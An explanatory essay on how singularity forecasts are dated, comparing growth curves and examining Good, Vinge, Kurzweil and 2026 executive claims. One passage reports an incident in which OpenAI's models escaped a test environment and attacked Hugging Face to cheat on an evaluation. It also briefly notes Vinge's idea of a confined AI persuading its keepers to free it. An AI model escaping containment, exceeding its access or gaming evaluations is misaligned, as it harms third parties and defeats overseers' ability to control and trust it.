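# How singularity forecasts are dated and what criteria define them

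## What a singularity forecast must specify

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history, after which technology or the economy advances far faster than before. Most versions attribute the break to machines that surpass human intelligence and then design still better machines, a process the mathematician I. J. Good named an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Others attribute it to population, knowledge and output reinforcing one another's growth over thousands of years. A singularity forecast gives a date for the break. Forecasters have published such dates since 1960, but the dates are hard to compare because the forecasters measured different things and often meant different things by "singularity".

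According to AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI safety, people who work on AI alignment now seldom use the word "singularity" because its meaning has become so loose. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings and notes that many writers combine several of them. Dated forecasts require distinguishing only three meanings.

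A singularity may be the point at which a curve fitted to past growth goes to infinity. It may be a threshold that a growing quantity crosses, such as the point at which machines outperform people; Ray Kurzweil's date of 2045 is of this kind. Or it may be an event after which prediction fails. Vernor Vinge (1998) gave a mild version of this idea in *Singularity*, where he wrote that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones.

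These meanings are hard to reconcile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted singularity writers into three schools and pointed out that their boldest claims contradict each other. Someone who extends today's rate of improvement in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that the future will still be predictable after those machines arrive and that they won't speed up chip design. An extrapolated curve is therefore usable, at best, up to the event it is used to date.

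A singularity defined as a failure of prediction has no trend of its own that can be extrapolated to a date. Sandberg judged that historical growth data can probably neither support nor undermine claims of such a singularity. He describes one attempt to quantify unpredictability, Kay Hamacher's model of a market in which small errors about prices and quantities grow exponentially. The limit on prediction in that model comes from the market's chaos and would exist without any superhuman mind. In practice, anyone who says that prediction will fail in 2040 has taken the year from a threshold forecast, which estimates when superhuman machines will arrive.

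A complete forecast includes a measurable quantity, data on its past values, a curve fitted to those data, a rule that turns the curve into a date, and an observation that would show the forecast wrong.

### The quantity and the data

The quantity may be the number of people alive, the yearly output of the world economy, the calculations a computer performs in a second, or the length of a task an AI system can finish. Each is a proxy for progress, and the choice among them affects the shape of the curve. Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, raised this difficulty for intelligence, because growth that is exponential on one scale is a straight line on the logarithm of that scale. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But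 Elo is a logarithmic score, so their odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so saying "AI is improving exponentially" means little without naming the measure.

Some of the quantities used in forecasts are themselves estimates. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes a "time horizon" for each major AI system, which is the length of software task that the system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for the AI systems than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. A jump in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes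 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and have the same height on a logarithmic chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

Forecasts also have data problems, especially when they rely on counts of historical events. Sandberg warned that recent times have left more records, that recent events seem more dramatic, and that forecasters can easily pick events that fit their expectations, knowingly or not. He saw a similar bias in the choice of curve, because people who already believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to try equations that produce one. He thought population figures were less prone to bias, but they do not necessarily track technology.

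### The curve

Let x be the quantity and t the time in years. In exponential growth x rises at a constant percentage rate:

dx/dt = kx, with the solution x = x₀e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the starting value and k is the growth rate. Every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69/k years. At 2 per cent a year that is about 35 years, whether x is going from 2 to 4 or from 2 billion to 4 billion. x eventually passes any level, but it is finite at every date.

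In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with x. The simplest case is:

dx/dt = kx², with the solution x = 1/(k(T − t))

At the date T the curve becomes infinite. Take x = 100/(50 − t), which starts at 2 in year 0. It takes 25 years to double from 2 to 4, 12.5 years from 4 to 8, and 6.25 years from 8 to 16. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 50 years, and x is infinite at t = 50. With these numbers the percentage growth rate always equals x, so x grows at 2 per cent a year when it is 2 and at 8 per cent when it is 8. In year 51 the formula gives minus 100, which is impossible as the size of a population or an economy.

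If dx/dt = kxⁿ, any n above 1 produces hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at a finite date, while n = 1 produces exponential growth. Ihor Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) derives the time remaining as 1/((n − 1)g), where g is the initial growth rate. For a quantity now growing at 2 per cent a year, n = 2 leaves 50 years, n = 1.5 leaves 100 and n = 1.1 leaves 500, so a modest error in the exponent can move the date by centuries. Some faster-than-exponential growth has no such date. Ord points out that double-exponential growth, e^(e^t), eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time.

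Logistic growth starts out like an exponential and then meets a ceiling, K:

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K), with the solution x = K/(1 + ce^(−kt))

The starting value fixes the constant c. While x is much smaller than K, the bracket in the equation is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket and the growth rate both fall towards 0. The curve is therefore S-shaped and steepest where x is half of K. Some writers in Sandberg's survey call that steepest point the singularity. Its date differs in kind from T, because progress is fastest at that point and slows afterwards.

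### The rule that gives the date

Fitting a hyperbola gives the date T at which the curve becomes infinite, which is a finite-time singularity. An exponential curve never becomes infinite. Walsh stressed this difference by comparing 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, with 2^t, which never does, and observed that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. To get a date, they have to choose a level of x and find the year in which the curve crosses it, which is a threshold date. The choice of level matters more when growth is slower. Raising the threshold tenfold always adds 3.3 doublings, which take 5 years if x doubles every 18 months and 83 years if it doubles every 25 years.

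Sandberg describes an argument by the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen that a model that produces an infinity is worthless. They required that knowledge never become infinite at a finite future date and never have arisen from nothing at a finite past date. In the equation dx/dt = kxⁿ, an n above 1 violates the first condition and an n below 1 violates the second, so only exponential growth satisfies both. Sandberg replied that nobody should expect such a simplified model to hold over infinite time. Newton's and Einstein's equations for gravity also contain infinities, and physicists take them to mark the limits of the theory. Ord reads growth models in the same way. On this reading, T is a date before which the equation must stop working, and the equation cannot be used to predict whether a new kind of growth, a plateau or a collapse comes next.

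Kendiukhov tried to make the rule precise by defining two kinds of singularity. A "weak" singularity occurs when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a "strong" singularity when machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. The date of a weak singularity depends on how the two intelligences are measured, and even a firm exponential trend is little help in predicting it if nobody knows how large the gap between them is. He argued that the strong form avoids these problems because a quantity approaching infinity passes every finite level, so a strong singularity implies a weak one wherever the threshold is set.

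His own illustration leaves much of the disagreement unresolved. It assumes that AI improves exponentially, doubling every 18 months, while human engineers do the work, and hyperbolically once AI is as capable as they are. He set the gap at a factor of 100 by comparing a computer that performs about 10^17 calculations per second with a median estimate of 10^19 for the brain. The exponential stage then takes 10 of the 12 years between 2019 and the singularity, so the strong date depends mostly on when AI matches human engineers. But the brain estimates he cites range from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25, a difference of about 57 years of progress at that pace, and by the lowest estimate computers had already overtaken the brain.

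Ord's analysis also undercuts the claim that the strong form includes every other form. A machine's average time between failures becomes infinite when its success rate reaches 100 per cent, but nothing else has to become infinite with it. A system that never fails at one kind of task may be worse than people at many others.

### The observation that would show it wrong

Waiting for the date to pass is a poor way to test a singularity forecast, and for some forecasts it doesn't work at all. Kendiukhov calls his date of about 2030 a lower bound, because the gap between AI and human intelligence is probably wider than he assumed and the feedback may be weaker. Only an earlier singularity could refute his forecast. A better test would detect a wrong curve before the date arrives, but this is difficult because hyperbolic, exponential and logistic curves look alike in their early stretches. The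 table below compares the hyperbola from the worked example with an exponential and a logistic curve that share its values in years 0 and 20.

| Year | Hyperbolic: 100/(50 − t) | Exponential: 2 × (5/3)^(t/20) | Logistic: 10/(1 + 4 × 2^(−t/20)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.58 | 2.61 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 30 | 5.00 | 4.30 | 4.14 |
| 40 | 10.00 | 5.56 | 5.00 |
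| 49 | 100.00 | 6.99 | 5.77 |

For the first 20 years, the hyperbola, the exponential and the logistic curve stay within 5 per cent of one another, so measurements with errors of that size could not distinguish them. But the hyperbola becomes infinite in year 50, the exponential reaches 100 in year 153, and the logistic curve never rises above 10.

Researchers have already disagreed over which curve fits real data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI systems, which METR had fitted with an exponential. The logistic curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so on that fit growth was already slowing when they published. They accepted that the data alone could not rule out either curve. Their newest system dated from November 2025. Nguyen and Fithian, using a longer METR series that runs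 to May 2026, still describe the growth as exponential. That is evidence against such an early plateau, though a later one remains possible.

Growth itself may be irregular, which adds noise beyond measurement error. Kendiukhov simulated hyperbolic growth with random shocks. The quantity became infinite after 25 periods without shocks, but with them, runs of the same equation reached infinity at very different times, such as after about 26, 85 or 180 periods, and some had not reached it by period 200. Stronger shocks also made hyperbolic growth look exponential. Ord concludes more generally, using mathematics, that no finite stretch of data can confirm or rule out a finite-time singularity unless the forecaster makes strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because the answer depends on how x will grow at levels it has not yet reached.

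Data can refute a particular equation if the forecaster has committed to it. Growth rates are useful for this because they diverge sooner than levels do. In year 30 of the example, x is growing at 5 per cent a year on the hyperbola, 2.6 per cent on the exponential and 2 per cent on the logistic curve. A forecaster who published the hyperbola in year 20 could have added that growth below 4 per cent in year 30 would refute it, which would have allowed a test two decades before the predicted singularity.

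## Good, Vinge and the 2026 claims that the singularity has begun

The best-known statements about a coming singularity name an event, usually the arrival of superhuman machines, without measuring anything, so they offer no growth rate to test. The word entered the discussion with a looser meaning. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used it in *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir of his friend, who was a founder of game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue.

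Ulam gave no date, did not mention intelligent machines and left it unclear whether he or von Neumann had chosen the word "singularity". He recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War had come true, but that von Neumann had also thought another calamity extremely likely soon afterwards, and none came. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted the remark as a precedent but noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary technical progress.

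### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good described the event that singularity forecasts try to date. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and argues that human survival depends on building one early. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. People would then no longer need to invent anything, provided that the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

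The word "all" in Good's definition ensures that the machine excels at machine design, which his argument requires. But it also makes the definition stricter than the argument needs. A machine that surpassed every engineer at designing AI but was hopeless at writing novels could start the same chain of improvement, so an intelligence explosion could begin before any machine met the definition. A machine could also meet the definition without setting off an explosion, if each further improvement proved much harder than the last.

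Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He did not extrapolate a trend to reach that judgment. He believed designers would first need to understand more about the brain, thought, or both, and he expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Good (1962) had described existing programs that played draughts and proved elementary theorems, occasionally with neater proofs than their programmers would have found, but he conceded that they had produced little original thought.

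The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Good had given a deadline, so the outcome counts against his forecast, but not decisively, because someone who gives events a 60 per cent chance should expect four in ten of them not to happen.

### Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented his essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA in March 1993. For him the essence of the singularity was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which progress would be much faster and existing models of the world would be useless. He saw four routes to it:

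- a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network that "wakes up", together with its users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

The essay gives both a deadline and a range of dates. In the abstract, Vinge wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. In the body, he mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To tie his own forecast to specific calendar years, he added: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Although 2023 has passed, the range has not ended, and it is the better basis for judging the forecast because Vinge offered it expressly as the more specific statement.

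Vinge's forecast relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so it depended on an estimate of how far computers lagged behind the brain. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to his own range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than researchers usually assume, which could put the gap at a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, the singularity might never happen. Instead, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work. Hardware performance kept improving, however.

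Vinge thought that matching the brain's hardware would not be enough and expected many false starts in developing the software, so he listed symptoms that people might notice on the way to the singularity. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, radical ideas would become commonplace ever sooner, and the idea of the singularity would itself become commonplace. He expected the singularity to arrive faster than any earlier technical revolution, with a trigger that might surprise even the researchers responsible. The "Post-Human era" would follow a month or two later, or perhaps a day or two.

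Vinge also distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is human-like but runs at high speed, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which differs in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind would ever arrive at a human insight, however fast it ran. His third route to superhuman intelligence, the "superhumanly intelligent user", makes the threshold even less clear. He estimated in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, so on a generous reading his criterion had nearly been met before he made his forecast.

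### The claims of 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, began his essay of 10 June 2025, *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025): "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, so the opening suggests a definite point of no return, but he later wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit". He described the use of AI tools in AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and acknowledged that this differs from a system rewriting its own code without human help.

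Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said several times in January 2026 that the singularity had begun. Electrek (2026), an electric vehicle news site, quotes two of these statements: "we have entered the Singularity" and "2026 is the year of the Singularity". In a podcast that month, according to the Italian news agency LaPresse (2026), he compared the singularity to an event horizon, as Altman had. He was more cautious on 31 January, when he wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity" in response to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another (Fortune, 2026).

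Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand. He gave a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across all kinds of intellectual work, rather than for the singularity. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he thought AGI could arrive within four years, or by about 2030.

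Altman dropped the qualifications on the Relentless podcast on 25 July, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connected the remark with an incident earlier that month, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post that mentioned the same incident.

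Neither man had said what he meant by the singularity, so journalists supplied their own definitions. Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as AI that surpasses humans. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, defined it as technology that can improve itself. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defined it as a threshold beyond which people cannot predict how the technology will advance. AI could meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. For example, it could speed up AI research while remaining worse than people at much else, and its progress could stay predictable throughout.

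Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, objected mainly that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term (*Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*). Hassabis may be an exception. TokenFeed, a minor website and a weak source, reports that he had earlier called the singularity "another word for a full AGI arriving" and said, only months before the conference, that it was "nowhere near". If the report is accurate, his "foothills" remark describes how close AGI is.

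### The claims against Good's and Vinge's criteria

AI systems in 2026 have solved open mathematical problems, found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and broken into the networks of real companies. These achievements don't satisfy Good's definition, which requires a machine to be far better than every person at every intellectual activity.

Marcus offered ten candidate tasks from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. By his count, AI could do no more than two of the ten. Marcus has a stake in the bet, so others may count differently, but even nine would not meet Good's condition.

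Benchmark scores are a weaker objection, because each test covers a narrow kind of task and a new AI system can overturn the result. Live Science cited ARC-AGI, a test of learning unfamiliar puzzles, on which the best AI system had scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July, against nearly 100 per cent for people. Even a perfect score would not satisfy Good's definition. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, raised an objection that does not depend on any single test. He told Live Science that AI's competence varies widely between tasks, and is strong in coding and mathematical proofs but weaker in common-sense reasoning.

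Good's argument allows the explosion to start without an ultraintelligent machine. This is Altman's best case, since AI now does a growing share of AI research, though under human direction. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the point at which AI improvements come mainly from AI was "slowly arriving". He was unimpressed, because people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and programmers have done so since the first compilers. His comparison shows that such a loop can run for a long time without an explosion, but not that a loop in which the tool also does the research would behave the same way. Still, Good's explosion leaves human intelligence "far behind", and Altman's "larval" stage had not done that.

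Vinge's account of the arrival fits the claims even less well. He expected the human era to end within days or months of the trigger. In October 2026, sixteen months after Altman declared that the takeoff had started, people still decided what OpenAI's models worked on and when to switch them off. Altman's gentle singularity differs from Vinge's in substance as well as mood, because it proceeds gradually while daily life stays much the same, without the break that gave the event its name.

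The Hugging Face attack doesn't show that the models were superhuman. Vinge argued that people could not keep a superhuman mind confined, because it would think of "helpful advice" that led its keepers to free it, but a system that isn't superhuman can also escape from a badly built enclosure. Crowcroft blamed poor isolation of the test environment, and Marcus pointed out that a person at OpenAI had launched the exercise without the company's ordinary safeguards. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models had been pursuing a task that people assigned and that OpenAI had been able to shut them down.

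The symptoms that Vinge expected along the way are easier to find. AI has moved into skilled work such as programming, although Marcus cites employers who are hiring people again after cutting staff. The trigger of the July incident surprised its researchers. The singularity has also become a commonplace notion, but this symptom is nearly worthless as evidence, because executives spread the notion themselves whenever they announce that the singularity has begun. At most, the symptoms support something like Hassabis's "foothills". Marcus called that the safer claim, and it is safer partly because nobody can say what would contradict it.

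### Making the event checkable

Unlike Good's forecast, the claim that the singularity has begun has no deadline by which it could be proved wrong. If AI advances quickly, people who make the claim can cite each new capability as confirmation, and if AI stalls for ten years, they can call those years the early stages. Leaving "singularity" undefined makes the claim even harder to disprove, because someone who turns out to be wrong about superhuman machines can say they meant self-improvement.

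Altman and Seth both observe that an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. Altman uses this to reassure readers that the change will feel manageable. Seth infers that feeling we are at a critical moment is no evidence that we are, and that people will recognise the singularity only in hindsight. His first inference is correct because an exponential has no special point, so Altman cannot derive "the moment" from what he calls "one smooth curve". The second holds only if the singularity is a stretch of such a curve. Examiners could recognise Good's machine without hindsight by testing it against the best human experts as soon as it was finished.

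Such a test requires a list of tasks fixed in advance, a human standard for each, independent judges and a date. The ten tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage are a start. Failing any item would prove that a machine was not ultraintelligent, but passing them all would not prove that it was, because no finite list can cover "all the intellectual activities" of humanity.

The explosion needs a separate test of speed. Altman came close to one when he wrote that progress would obviously be different if AI allowed "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", which would be 10 or 120 times the present rate. His claim can't be checked, because he didn't name a measure of research output or a year by which it would reach the lower rate. In the same essay, he predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems capable of novel insights and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in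 the real world. The mathematical results of 2026 are good evidence for the first prediction. Neither prediction is about a singularity, and both could come true without one.

Vinge's range runs to the end of 2030. If no superhuman intelligence exists by then, he will have been wrong by his own standard, unless we count a person with a capable AI assistant as a superhuman intelligence.

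## Kurzweil's date of 2045

Vinge judged the date partly from opinions about when computer hardware would match the brain. Ray Kurzweil based a calculation on the same comparison and arrived at 2045, the best-known singularity date. Kurzweil is an American inventor whose many patents, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), cover electronic synthesizers, early text-recognition software and devices for blind people. His threshold date is based on the number of calculations per second (cps) that a fixed sum of money buys, which he projects along a curve derived from what he calls the law of accelerating returns.

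### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that biological and technological evolution both speed up because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. For example, engineers use today's computers to design faster ones. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds progress further. Kurzweil supported this claim with a chart of historical milestones, but his date depends on his data for computers. He plotted speed per $1,000 for 49 calculating machines, starting with those used in the 1890 United States census. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

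The essay includes a small mathematical model. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, the equation for exponential growth. Knowledge and computing power then double at regular intervals, so this loop alone doesn't reproduce the shrinking doubling times in his data. To get those, Kurzweil added spending on computation, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially too:

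dW/dt = c₂NV, where N = N₀e^(nt)

The solution is W = W₀e^(a(e^(nt) − 1)), where a = c₁c₂N₀/n. This is double-exponential growth, so a date still requires a threshold. (The solution printed in the essay contains a slip. It simplifies to an exponent in t², which grows more slowly than a double exponential.)

The extra acceleration comes entirely from N, the spending on computing, and the model does not explain why that spending should keep growing exponentially. If it levelled off, computing power would grow at an ordinary exponential rate. The model also assumes that better computers never become harder to design. Kurzweil called the link between computing power (V) and knowledge (W) conservative, because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. But if computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge, the basic loop would make it grow linearly instead of doubling at regular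 intervals.

Kurzweil then fitted a double exponential to the twentieth-century data:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The table below gives some values of this formula and the doubling times that follow from it.

| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 5 × 10^16 | 0.9 years |
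| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 0.7 years |

From 2000 onwards, the curve counts the simple calculations that neural networks use. Kurzweil assumed these were at least a hundred times cheaper than an ordinary processor's calculations.

### From one brain to 2045

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, used this kind of curve to date the singularity. He first estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from parts that researchers had already imitated. The roboticist Hans Moravec had calculated that a computer would need about 10^9 instructions per second to match the retina's image processing. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the part of the retina that does this processing, which gives roughly 10^14 for the whole brain. Similar estimates based on hearing and the cerebellum gave 10^14 and 10^15. Kurzweil adopted 10^16 calculations per second to be safe. He thought that simulating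 every neuron in detail would take about 10^19.

The rest is multiplication, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs from the book:

1. One brain performs about 10^16 cps, so 10 billion brains perform about 10^26.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps, as much as all human brains together.
3. The world will spend about $10^12 a year on computation, which is a billion times $1,000.
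4. The computers built in one year will therefore perform 10^26 × 10^9 = 10^35 cps, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil regarded that as a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" and set the date at 2045.

Kurzweil expected machines to match humanity's computing capacity well before 2045. He estimated that $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second (cps) in the early 2030s, so $10^12 of spending in one year would buy 10^26 cps, the same as all human brains combined. He thought specialised chips and idle computers on the internet could raise the total to 10^29 cps, a thousand times humanity's capacity. He did not count this as the singularity, because he thought it would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough.

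The date therefore depends on the multiple of a billion, for which Kurzweil gave no calculation. AI Impacts accepts that a billion might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened, but sees no reason why the events of the 2030s would be less disruptive than those of the 2040s. It also notes that Kurzweil compares the computers built in one year with all living brains, when he should have counted all the computers in use. If computers last a few years, correcting this changes the total by a small factor and the date by a year or two.

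### How far the date can move

Multiplying by 1,000 takes about ten doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a thousandfold change in the threshold, the estimate for the brain or the amount spent moves the date by about ten years. If it doubles every two years, the date moves by about twenty. Kurzweil's numbers for the brain, 10^16 and 10^19, differ by a factor of 1,000.

He thought such errors mattered less. In the book he calculated that an estimate for the brain that was too low by a factor of 1,000 would delay the singularity by only about eight years, a factor of a million by 15, and a factor of a billion by 21. These delays are shorter because he assumed the doublings keep coming faster.

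The date depends on the same assumption. Computing power per dollar must double about 30 times in 13 years, or once every five months, to go from 10^17 cps per $1,000 in, say, 2032 to 10^26 in 2045. That is even faster than Kurzweil's 2001 formula predicts. The table below places his parity between new machines and humanity in 2032 and shows when yearly output would reach various multiples of human capacity if the doubling time stayed constant and spending remained at $10^12.

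| Multiple of all human capacity | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2042 | 2045 | 2052 |
| 1 million | 2052 | 2059 | 2072 |
| 1 billion | 2062 | 2072 | 2092 |

Some of Kurzweil's other statements imply slower growth. In *Questions and Answers*, a text published to accompany the book, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a thousand human brains, or 10^19 cps, by 2030. If that figure then doubled every year, it would reach 10^26 cps in 2053. Even the favourable starting point therefore gives a date eight years after 2045, unless progress in hardware accelerates.

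### The price of computing since 2005

By Kurzweil's own figures, computing power per dollar grew about a twentieth as much between 2005 and 2023 as he had predicted. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and presents this as proof that the singularity is on schedule. His price chart ends in 2023, so computing power per dollar doubled about every 16 months, the rate he gives elsewhere in the book. Doubling every year, as he claimed in 2005, would have multiplied it by about 260,000 over the same 18 years, and the 2001 formula gives about 220,000.

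The growth is still enormous and roughly exponential, but the doubling time has not steadily shortened, and the 2045 date depends on that second exponential. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil compared the mainframe he had shared as a student with a mobile phone that was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful. He said that this billionfold gain had taken about four decades and that the next would take 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months. At 16 months per doubling, the next billionfold gain would take 40 years.

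A single product offers a rough check on the curve's level as well as its slope. In January 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, launched the GeForce RTX 5080 graphics card at $999. Nvidia rates it at about 1.8 × 10^15 operations per second for neural networks, counting very low-precision arithmetic and assuming that the chip can skip half of the calculations. In ordinary single-precision arithmetic the card performs about 5.6 × 10^13 operations per second, about a thirtieth as many.

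Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 cps by 2020. The generous count falls short of that by a factor of five or six and the ordinary count by a factor of nearly 180, and the card also requires a computer. Under the 2001 formula, hardware would have reached the generous figure in mid-2020 and the ordinary one in late 2015. The hardware was therefore four to nine years behind the curve, depending on what counts as a calculation. The smaller delay is probably the fairer measure, since the curve was meant to count neural-network calculations.

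At 16 months per doubling, a $1,000 card would reach 10^17 operations per second between about 2033 and 2039. At least on the generous count, that is close to the early 2030s, Kurzweil's date for parity with humanity. The billionfold multiple would take another 40 years.

Kurzweil could answer that AI will soon design the chips, and that hardware will then improve much faster. That may be true, but the date would then depend on how much AI speeds up research, which cannot be inferred from a chart of past hardware prices.

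### One date and several criteria

Kurzweil's criterion has changed over the years more than his date has.

| Work | Criterion | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Essay of 2001 | $1,000 buys 2 × 10^26 cps, the capacity of all human brains | about 2049 |
| Book of 2005 | One year's new computers have a billion times the capacity of all human brains | 2045 |
| Book of 2024 | People extend their own minds "many millions-fold" | 2045 |

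The first two criteria are nearly the same. If $1,000 buys the capacity of all human brains and the world spends $10^12 a year on computing, a year's new machines have a billion times that capacity. The essay lists the $1,000 price as a hardware milestone for 2049, in a series that begins with the capacity of a single brain for $1,000 in about 2023. The book halves the estimate of the brain's capacity, which moves the date less than a year earlier, and the rest of the difference comes from a slightly steeper curve. The book is also inconsistent on this point, since Kurzweil writes in another passage that $1,000 of computing will exceed all human brains "by 2050".

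In 2024, Kurzweil instead defined the singularity as the merging of human brains with AI, through layers of artificial neurons in the cloud. His multiple of "many millions" compares one person's enlarged mind with the same person's biological brain. If 10 billion people equally shared the 10^35 cps of the earlier forecast, each would have 10^25 cps, a billion times the capacity of one brain. "Many millions" is lower than that, perhaps by a factor of 100 or more. At 16 months per doubling, a threshold 100 times lower would be reached about nine years sooner, which would make up for much of the slower growth in hardware.

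Kurzweil did not recalculate his date when the price data changed, and he did not explain why a millionfold gain would be a singularity when he had once required a billionfold one. It would still be unfair to conclude that he weakened his criterion to keep the date, because his 2005 book already described a merger between people and machines, and his later book refers back to it for the derivation.

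Kurzweil's verbal definitions are even looser. In his questions and answers, the singularity comes when technical progress is so fast that unenhanced human intelligence can no longer follow it. This criterion depends on human understanding, so calculations per second cannot show whether it has been met. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of the 2024 book, calls his singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

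### Human-level AI by 2029 and the wager with Kapor

Kurzweil also gives a date of 2029 for human-level AI, which he first published in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and has repeated since. His criterion is the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who exchange text messages with it cannot tell it from a person. He based the date on his expectation that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2020 and that the software would take about ten years longer. He expected researchers to develop the software by scanning the brain in increasing detail and copying its methods.

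Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil in 2002 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their wager, for $20,000 in total, was the first on the website Long Bets, where the winnings go to charity. Alan Turing never specified how to run his test, so the two men wrote their own rules. Three judges each interview a computer and three people, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

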